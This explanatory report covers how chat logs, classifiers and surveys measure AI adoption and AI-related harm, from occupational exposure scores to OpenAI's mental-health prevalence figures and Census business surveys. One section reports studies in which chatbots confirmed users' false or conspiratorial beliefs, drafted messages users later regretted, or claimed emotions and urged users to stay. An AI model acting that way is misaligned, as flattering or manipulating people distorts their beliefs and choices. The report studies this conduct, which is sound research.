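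If dividing by ψ overcorrects, large occupations with few chats will get inflated scores. This may have happened to the composite. Its most exposed occupations originally included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. After reweighting, the top three were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations. Clerks and customer service staff may well be more exposed than their raw scores indicated, but their size alone could have moved them up.

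Massenkoff and McCrory had built the composite to compare exposure with official projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034, and Yin and Ogut also repeated this comparison with the reweighted composite. Originally, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade. Reweighting reduced the difference to 0.38 points. Substituting other sources changed the result far more, to 1.50 points lower with Copilot data and 1.74 points higher with ChatGPT data, though the ChatGPT data covered only broad occupational groups. With a survey measure of AI use at work, projected growth was 1.67 points higher, so replacing logs with a survey does not resolve the disagreement either.

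### The people reweighting cannot reach

Even a perfect correction for occupation would leave out everyone who doesn't use the platform. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks in the United States use generative AI for their jobs. A researcher can give those users' conversations more weight until receptionists make up the right share of the total, but this treats the other 92.4% as though they used AI in the same way.

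People in the same job often differ in whether they use AI, and occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in which workers use it. Bick and colleagues also studied whether workers use AI for particular tasks, and found that the task itself explained 11% of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13%, while accounting for some individuals using AI for more of their tasks than others raised it to 44%. The characteristics that researchers normally use to reweight a sample therefore explain little of who uses AI.

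People also disappear from the logs when they stop using the product. If a translator's clients switch to AI and the translator leaves the profession, the translator's chats about translation stop appearing in the logs. Yin and Ogut conclude that logs are better evidence of AI helping its users than of AI replacing workers. For the same reason, logs would not show what happened to someone who stopped using a chatbot after taking bad advice from it.

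Correcting for selection is even harder when the subject is harm. Yin and Ogut can divide by employment in each occupation because governments publish those figures. To correct for the possibility that lonely people use chatbots more, a researcher would need to know how lonely users are compared with everyone else, which chat logs don't record. Inferring loneliness from the conversations would add errors like those Zaman and Garimella found when a model guessed users' age and gender.

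### Asking workers about their own tasks

Bick and colleagues surveyed a sample of the population, including people who don't use AI. Their Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. It has run since 2020, and quarterly since August 2024, when they added questions about generative AI. In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

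The O*NET database contains thousands of tasks, too many for a survey to ask about, so since August 2025 this one has narrowed them down in two steps. Respondents first type in their job title and choose the closest match from a list. The survey then shows them the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for that occupation. They tick the ones they do, and those who use generative AI at work also tick the ones they regularly use it for. If 200 respondents prepare research reports and 120 of them regularly use AI to do so, the adoption rate for that task is 60%, which is close to the real figure. Across four rounds of the survey, no task had a rate above 70%.

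The respondents also come from a selected group, a panel of about 15 million people who signed up to take surveys for a small payment. They may be keener on technology than average. Bick and colleagues try to correct for this by setting targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weighting the answers to match official statistics. The weighted sample also resembles the population in ways they did not adjust for, such as earnings and industry. But among graduates, those who studied computing, mathematics or statistics are the most overrepresented, which may mean the sample leans towards people who like AI.

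### Why so many chats count as editing

Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with data from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot across O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. For Copilot, they used the activities that Tomlinson and colleagues judged users to be attempting, rather than those the chatbot performed. The correlation with the survey was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot. Correlations among the three sets of logs were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

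A few very large categories cause most of the disagreement. In each comparison between the survey and a chatbot, ten of the 332 activities account for at least 86% of the total squared difference. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the activities, are much higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the logs and 0.62 to 0.69 between the logs. The sources are moderately similar in which activities are common, but they differ in how common those activities are.

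The largest category in each source shows where they part ways:

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct organisational operations or activities | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

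(The first four columns of figures are shares of all AI use in each source.)

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit documents. O*NET describes most jobs by their purpose, so a lawyer's editing comes under drafting legal documents and a scientist's under preparing research reports. A classifier that works only from the text of a chat often can't tell which task applies. A request to tighten three pasted paragraphs fits "edit written materials" whoever sent it, so that category includes editing by lawyers, scientists, nurses and estate agents. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data. O*NET puts this under researching topics in the professor's field, but a classifier may choose "analyze data to identify trends", which isn't on O*NET's list of tasks for economics professors.

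The label is a fair description of what the person was doing, but it can mislead a researcher who uses it to infer the person's occupation. If 1,000 chats are about editing and only 50 come from professional editors, assigning all of them to occupations that list editing as a task would make editors look 20 times as active as they are. Several studies of AI and employment use occupational scores built in roughly this way.

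The same problem affects Yin and Ogut's ratios, although they present selection and misclassification as separate mechanisms. They argue that misclassification can't explain the difference between Claude's two channels because the same classifier labels both. But the classifier could make more mistakes on one channel than the other, since the two contain different kinds of requests.

Asking users for their job title would help only partly. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's finding that people use ChatGPT for work outside their roles, possibly because they have no specialist to ask. If a café owner drafts a lease with ChatGPT, a classifier given the owner's job title might wrongly file the chat under running a restaurant.

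The survey's figure of 0.1% for editing is misleading too, because most respondents never see editing among their ten activities and so can't tick it. When earlier rounds asked about basic activities instead, writing was the most common use of AI, as it was in OpenAI's data on work messages. The survey also counts each ticked task once, whether it takes five minutes of the week or most of it, and it misses AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions.

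Broader categories reduce the disagreement. With nine groups of activities instead of 332, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rises from 0.38 to 0.94, and the survey's correlation with each rises to nearly 0.6. Copilot still matches none of the others. Bick and colleagues suggest that basic activities such as writing or analysing would suit chat logs better than O*NET's detailed tasks.

### What logs are good at

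Some of the gap would remain even with perfect labels, because logs and surveys count different things. The number of chats about a task depends on how many people do the task, what share of them use AI for it, and how many chats each of them needs. Two invented tasks show how this works for 1,000 workers:

| Task | Workers who do it | Share using AI for it | AI users | Chats per user | Total chats |
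|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a weekly report | 400 | 20% | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Debugging software | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 | 400 |

Twice as many people use AI for help with reports as for debugging, but debugging accounts for five times as many chats. A survey like that of Bick and colleagues counts people, while a log counts chats, which are the better guide to where AI is doing the most work. Despite their criticism, Yin and Ogut say that logs show how intensively active users rely on AI for different tasks, at a scale and frequency that no survey matches.

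Usage logs can provide much larger samples than surveys. Bick and colleagues report adoption rates for tasks with as few as 20 respondents. If half of 20 people use AI for a task, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, and even if none of them do, the true rate could be as high as 14%. A sample of a million Claude conversations is enough to estimate how common a task is with a relative error of about 6%, even if the task makes up only 0.1% of them. A survey can also establish that a lawyer regularly uses AI for research, but a log would be needed to show whether the lawyer asks one quick question or argues about a precedent for 40 rounds.

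Logs can also contribute to estimates for a whole population if a survey measures how many people use the product. If a company found a worrying pattern among 2% of its users, and a representative survey found that 30% of adults used the product, the pattern would affect about 0.6% of adults. The company could not calculate that figure from its logs alone, and a survey of 5,000 adults would include only about 30 of those affected.

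## Counting signs of harm in conversations

If a company finds a worrying pattern among 2% of its users, the figure could describe any of three things:

- A **risk factor** is something about the chatbot's behaviour or the user's situation that makes harm more likely. If a chatbot tells a lonely user that it would miss them, both the remark and the loneliness are risk factors.
- A **potential harm** is an exchange that could leave the user worse off. For example, a user asks whether the neighbours are spying on them, and the chatbot replies that they clearly are.
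- A **realised harm** means that the user is in fact worse off, perhaps because they believed the chatbot and moved out.

If the user moves out and never tells the chatbot, the log contains only a potential harm. If they later write "I confronted them and they called the police", it contains evidence of a realised harm, although only in the user's own words. Some alarming messages show no effect of AI. Someone who opens a chat by saying that they plan to kill themselves is in danger, but the chatbot hasn't replied yet, so the message is at most a risk factor in a study of AI's effects.

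### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures, which cover signs of distress or attachment in users, come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
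|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The two suicide percentages use different definitions. The figure for users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. The rows also overlap, since one person can show several signs. The number of people showing at least one sign could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

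The same announcement reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. They were not judging which users were ill, so their agreement is not evidence that the 0.07% or 0.15% is accurate. The agreement is also weaker than it sounds, because two people who each approved half of the responses at random would agree 50% of the time.

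OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. Better responses reduce a risk factor, but users could still be just as distressed as before.

OpenAI has since published little that would update the three estimates. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at over 900 million and described new ways of testing the models, but gave no new prevalence figures. If the old rate of 0.15% still held, 900 million users would include 1.35 million people in that group.

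In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures measure only time, and a teenager in crisis might need just five minutes to describe a plan. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), adds that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of their conversations that included a reminder to take a break. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway.

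### Why rare signs are hard to count

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the sign that it does not flag. When a sign is rare, even a classifier with very high specificity can produce many false alarms, because so many people don't have the sign.

Suppose 0.15% of a million users really show a sign, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%. It will flag 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity:

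| | Specificity of 99.9% | Specificity of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other users flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of all users flagged | 0.23% | 1.1% |
| Share of flagged users who are true cases | 57% | 12% |

The last row is the classifier's *precision*. Even with a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent for most purposes, seven out of eight flags are wrong and the flagged rate is more than seven times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and says it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

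If researchers know the two accuracy figures, they can work backwards from the flagged rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first column, this gives (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00135 / 0.899, which is the correct 0.15%.

The difficulty is that the answer depends on tiny differences in specificity. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 0.15% of 800 million users:

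| Specificity | Corrected rate | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167% | 1.33 million |
| 99.95% | 0.111% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 445,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.8% | −0.056% | Impossible |

Lowering the assumed specificity by 0.15 percentage points reduces the estimate from 1.33 million people to zero. A small test would not show which row is right, because even a classifier with a specificity of 99.8% would have about a 14% chance of producing no false alarms on 1,000 harmless examples. OpenAI did not report sensitivity or specificity in its announcement, or explain whether it corrected its estimates for classifier errors.

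Errors in sensitivity distort the estimate less than errors in the false-alarm rate. Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the corrected estimate, but it cannot reduce an estimate of a million people to zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rare violations of platform rules, and therefore recommends devoting most checks to content that doesn't break the rules. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would need to check about 190,000 harmless examples. That is expensive, and it conflicts with promises that staff won't read private conversations.

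*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a careful, smaller-scale evaluation of a mental health chatbot, using 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research. A model rated each conversation four times for suicide and self-harm risk, and clinicians who couldn't see its ratings reviewed a random sample of 600. If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample of n conversations, the true rate of missed cases is unlikely to exceed 3/n, which is 0.5% for a sample of 600. That limit is useful for a mental health service, but it is more than three times the rate OpenAI reported for suicidal planning.

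Classifiers sometimes overcount and sometimes undercount. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police logs, correcting a model's labels with human review lowered the estimated prevalence of all four types of vulnerability. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with customer-service-style agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula cannot fix such an undercount, because it always gives zero or less when the flagged rate is zero.

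A dispute over ChatGPT's alerts to parents shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure sensitivity. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to take effect, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if they are right, the result doesn't show how many cases OpenAI's prevalence estimates missed, because an alert system may have a higher threshold than a classifier that only counts cases.

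False alarms also accumulate when a company classifies messages but reports users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and the company counts a user as a case if any of their messages is flagged. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 25 messages in a week has a 0.25% chance of being wrongly counted, and someone who sends 500 has a 4.9% chance. The company would report heavy users as about 20 times as likely to show signs of distress, even if none of its users were distressed.

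### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The most detailed public study of potential harm in real conversations is the one by Sharma and colleagues, published in January 2026. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They looked for three corresponding kinds of distortion:

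- **Reality distortion**, as when the chatbot confirms that a technical glitch is proof of a conspiracy.
- **Value judgement distortion**, as when a user lets the chatbot decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion**, as when a user hands over a personal decision or sends a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical chats, and those in which the user had malicious intent, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for every kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also checked for evidence that the distortion had happened, such as the user regretting a message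 they had sent.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Realised (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.5% | 0.048% (0.045% to 0.052%) |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | 0.5% | None detected |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.9% | 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%) |

The margin of error on the 0.076% is about 0.004 percentage points. Mild potential for each kind was much more common, appearing in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

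In cases of reality distortion, Claude endorsed what the user already believed more often than it invented falsehoods. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so the potential for distortion usually grew during the conversation. The potential for the other two kinds of distortion was more often stable. Users rarely pushed back on Claude's answers.

About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion were realised cases, as were about one in 50 of those with action distortion. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most users with distorted beliefs still held them, but those who had sent messages written by Claude often regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Anthropic describes this as reasonable evidence, but not confirmation, that people acted on the conversations.

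The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, and they don't account for classifier errors. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Even one-level errors can distort the count of severe cases, because moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the reported severe cases.

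Such errors occurred on another of the study's scales, which was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master". In the second most common pattern among conversations that the model rated moderate or severe, users instead made Claude call *them* "Master".

The evidence for the realised rates is even weaker. Sharma and colleagues refined those classifiers on a handful of positive examples and found none for value judgements. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious false positives when they searched for examples. That rules out a very bad classifier, but one false positive in 10,000 conversations would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

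They also suggest that the realised rates are probably lower bounds, because people misled by an answer may not notice or may not return to complain. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms inflate the rates, and nobody has measured which error is larger. The figures also don't extend to other chatbots, whose models and users differ from Claude's.

### Ratings and trends in the feedback data

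Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which also shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of these rated exchanges to study what users thought of risky conversations and how often they occurred over time.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. The share was below average when a user appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, partly because the classifier looked for regret as one sign of this. It remained above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

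A company that relied on complaints to find harm would therefore tend to miss this kind. But the comparison doesn't prove that users prefer to be misled, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses. Selecting answers by its scores neither reduced such responses nor increased them much.

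The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The same classifier labelled every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise. A shift towards riskier topics explains at most part of it, because the rate also rose within those topics.

The people who leave feedback may have changed, though. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one quarter, of which 20 are disempowering, 480 are rated because of basic mistakes and 500 are rated for other reasons. A better model then halves the number of basic mistakes. If nothing else changes, users now rate 760 conversations, and the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.6% even though there are still only 20 such conversations.

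The same thing can happen without a feedback button. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's 800 million users show a sign of distress, and 100 million people join with a rate of 0.3%. The overall rate rises to about 0.17%, even though nobody's condition has changed. The rate can also rise if existing users become more willing to tell a chatbot about problems they already had. A company could test for the effect of new users by calculating the rate separately for people who joined at different times. Greater willingness to confide is harder to distinguish from greater distress, because both appear in the log as more people talking about their problems.

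The increase on Claude began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months. A new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

### Measuring the chatbot's behaviour instead

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft look only for risk factors in what the chatbot writes, so that they don't have to infer what happened to the user. Such effects are hard to infer because the same affectionate reply might comfort one person and deepen another's isolation, and any damage may build up over months.

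Four of the eight signs counted are claims the chatbot makes about itself: that it is conscious, has emotions, has a body or has lived a human life. In the other four, the chatbot asks the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user invade somebody's privacy.

Akpinar and colleagues' most precise detector uses a low-compute classifier to flag suspicious responses, each of which a language model must then confirm. On test responses labelled by a person, its precision was 86% and its sensitivity 76%, averaged across the eight behaviours. They then ran this detector and three others on about 10,000 responses from the public WildChat collection, and on 6,237 from people whose chats showed behaviour linked to delusions.

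| Detector | Responses flagged in WildChat | Responses flagged in delusion-linked chats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Neural network | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Language model | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| Two-stage detector | 1.5% | 14.9% |

All four found far more risk factors in the delusion-linked chats, which suggests that they detect something relevant. Once a behaviour appeared in those chats, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next response.

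The detectors disagree too much for anyone to read the percentages as prevalence. In WildChat, the highest percentage is more than nine times the lowest. The two-stage detector also flags more WildChat responses (1.5%) than the language model does alone (0.4%), which is odd because the two-stage detector flags a behaviour only if the language model confirms it. Repeated runs of a language model can give different answers, but this gap is large.

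Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In excerpts from the companion app Replika, the language model flagged 26.7% of responses as claims to have a body. Most of the flagged responses contained stage directions, such as a character hugging the user. Before counting, researchers have to decide whether these are claims to have a body or just fiction.

This approach is practical because it needs little of what the user wrote and measures the part of the conversation that the company can change. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual. They have not yet shown that users who see more of these behaviours end up worse off, so a company could reduce all eight without helping anyone.

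Outsiders can also test for risk factors without access to private conversations. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Because the users were simulated, the results show how chatbots respond to users in crisis but not how many such users there are.

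### From a million signs to a million harms

It is tempting to go from "more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT" to "AI harms more than a million people a week". The argument needs four premises:

1. The classifier is right about who shows the sign.
2. The sign indicates that the person has the condition.
3. The condition is more common among users than it would ordinarily be.
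4. AI caused the excess.

Logs can support the first premise if the company checks enough conversations, including a very large number that the classifier did not flag. They also help somewhat with the second, because the rest of a conversation may show that a flagged message came from a novelist's draft or a question about a suicidal friend. But a transcript is not enough to diagnose someone, and some people won't explain why they are asking.

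Testing the third premise requires data on people outside the logs. Platformer cites data showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of the age group would have them in an average week, which is more than OpenAI's 0.15%. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI counted signs of planning or intent among users of all ages and countries, and many people with suicidal thoughts would never tell a chatbot. But it shows that 0.15% is not obviously above the ordinary rate.

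Nobody could have been emotionally attached to ChatGPT before it existed, so the third and fourth premises are easy to accept in this case. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because an attachment isn't necessarily harmful. OpenAI's category is meant to capture attachment that harms people's relationships or well-being, or interferes with their obligations. A chat log may contain hints of these effects, but seldom enough evidence to establish them.

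The fourth premise is the hardest to support because distressed people may seek out chatbots. A company could make some progress by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model and comparing how many in each group later show the sign. This would show whether one version is worse, but not what would have happened to the users without a chatbot.

Some invented numbers show how much the premises matter. If 1.2 million users are flagged and 57% of the flags are correct, 684,000 people are left. If 80% of those have the condition, 547,000 remain. If the ordinary rate of the condition accounts for 90% of them, the excess is about 55,000, and if AI caused half of the excess, it harmed about 27,000 people. Harm to 27,000 people would still be a very serious problem, but that is about a fortieth of the original figure. Other guesses would give zero or several hundred thousand.

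The true number could also be higher than this calculation allows. A chatbot that encouraged someone who was already suicidal would do terrible harm without adding anyone to the count. The figures would also miss a person whose delusion never came up in a chat. The 1.2 million would, however, still include a suicidal user whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend.

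## What surveys of people and firms add

Surveys can reach people who don't appear in chat logs, including those who don't use AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, questioned 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers don't use AI for their jobs even once a month.

Surveys can also cover people's circumstances. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), which draws on a Census Bureau survey, reports AI use in 40% of households with incomes under $25,000 and 77% of those with $150,000 or more. Respondents can list every product they use, so a survey can count someone who writes code with Claude, drafts emails with Copilot and discusses a divorce with ChatGPT as one person, who would appear as three light users in the three companies' logs.

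A good survey also has a known *sampling frame*, the list from which researchers draw the sample. A chatbot company has no such list of the people who never signed up. For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses a year from its register and sends questions to about 200,000 of them every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 20,000 answered each time in late 2025. The Bureau knows the size, industry and state of the firms that didn't answer, so it can give more weight to similar firms that did.

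Weighting can't correct for differences that the register doesn't record. Suppose 18% of firms use AI, and those firms are more likely to answer the survey, perhaps because the subject interests them more. If 12% of them answer, compared with 9.5% of other firms, the survey's estimate of AI use would be nearly 22%.

### Panels and repeated cross-sections

Researchers who want to track change can question a new sample each time, which is a *repeated cross-section*, or return to the same people, which is a *panel*. In this invented example, 1,000 people report how many hours a week they spend with friends:

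| Group | People | Hours in January | Hours in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot users | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Light users | 300 | 10 | 12 |
| Non-users | 600 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

A repeated cross-section that asked only about friends would find an average of ten hours both times. If the June survey also asked about chatbots, it would find that heavy users spent the least time with friends, but they might always have been solitary. Only the panel shows that their time with friends fell by six hours a week. The chatbot may still not be the cause, since someone whose relationship ended in March might have started talking to a chatbot and stopped going out because of the breakup.

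For its business survey, the Census Bureau questions the same panel of firms every 12 weeks for a year, then replaces the whole sample. It publishes the results as a series of averages. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Census figures. That rise of 7.3 percentage points could mean that 7.3% of firms started using AI and none stopped, or that 12.3% started and 5% stopped. The second case would suggest that many firms found AI disappointing. Linking each firm's answers over time would help to distinguish the two, but no firm was surveyed for the whole period because the Bureau replaced the sample in July.

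### How the wording changed the answer

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group reports that the share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November, the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17.3%, reaching about 18% by the end of the year. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write adverts could have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

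The two series don't overlap, partly because a government shutdown interrupted the survey just before the change. Some of the jump may therefore be real growth, but probably not much, because adoption under the old question had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or well under one point every two months.

The new wording also changed how industries compare. Allen reports that the share of firms that said they used AI rose by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Professional firms were therefore less than three times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI, down from nearly five times.

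The wording of a question can also affect trends. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, the rate for companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. The earlier fall may have been noise. But a company that moved its AI tools from making products to handling invoices would also have dropped out of the old count, even if it used AI as much as before.

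The question changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Firms now answer a question about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The examples in the question also changed, from machine learning and voice recognition to data analysis and tools for marketing or coding.

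The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many firms. The first group to see the new name reported 24.2%, up from 21.8% when the same group answered 12 weeks earlier. The wording is therefore unlikely to have caused a large drop, although growth in AI use over those 12 weeks could hide a small one. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still say "AI". Questions in different federal surveys may therefore no longer match.

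Readers can also misinterpret a question that hasn't changed. USAFacts states that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the survey asked whether *anyone in the household* had used them in the past two months. The share of individuals who used them could be well below 57%. For example, if every household had two adults who each had a 34.5% chance of using AI, independently of each other, someone would have used it in 57% of households.

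### Firms, workers and jobs

The percentage of firms that use AI counts a café and a bank equally. Researchers can instead weight each firm by its number of employees. If nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but those firms employ 55% of the workers. Neither figure measures the share of workers who use AI, which would be 10% if 20 people at the large firm used it.

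*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, reports both kinds of rate from a longer set of AI questions. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and those firms employed 32% of workers. But staff used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, so some were using it at firms that hadn't formally adopted it. A question about "this business" can easily miss that use.

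Allen compared three surveys of AI use from late 2025. The Census survey found that 18% of firms used AI, while Bick and colleagues' survey found that 41% of workers did. The Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives found that firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce. Allen attributes the differences mainly to what each survey counts. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but have 56% of the jobs, and they use AI the most.

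The later Census figure of 32% suggests that weighting explains less of the gap between the two business surveys than Allen supposed, since it closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as question wording, which firms take part, and who fills in the form. About 10% or 11% of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, but even if all of those firms did, the unweighted rate would rise only to about 29%.

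The Census Bureau has also twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased it and 2.6% said AI had decreased it. Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok concludes that the overwhelming majority of firms using AI report no effect on jobs.

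Whether "overwhelming" is accurate depends on which firms the percentages cover. If they are shares of firms that use AI, about one in 23 of those firms reported a change. If they are shares of all firms, and only 18% use AI, the 4.3% reporting a change would be nearly a quarter of the firms that use it. The percentages also count firms rather than jobs, so a company that cut one job counts the same as a company of equal size that cut hundreds.

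Employers don't always report AI's effects truthfully. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes that some may blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, to seem innovative. Others may play down job losses from AI to avoid upsetting staff or encouraging a tax on AI.

Even honest employers can't report effects they don't see. A travel agency that lays off two people after losing bookings to a rival that uses AI may truthfully answer that its own use of AI had no effect on employment. The Congressional Research Service gives a precedent from trade. Between 2004 and 2011, employers who made mass layoffs attributed about 11,000 job losses a year to work moving abroad. Later studies linked rising imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year. The figures aren't fully comparable, because only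 the first is limited to mass layoffs, but employers' answers clearly missed much of the effect of trade.

### What executives and employees expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms were using AI, and that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Yet more than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee.

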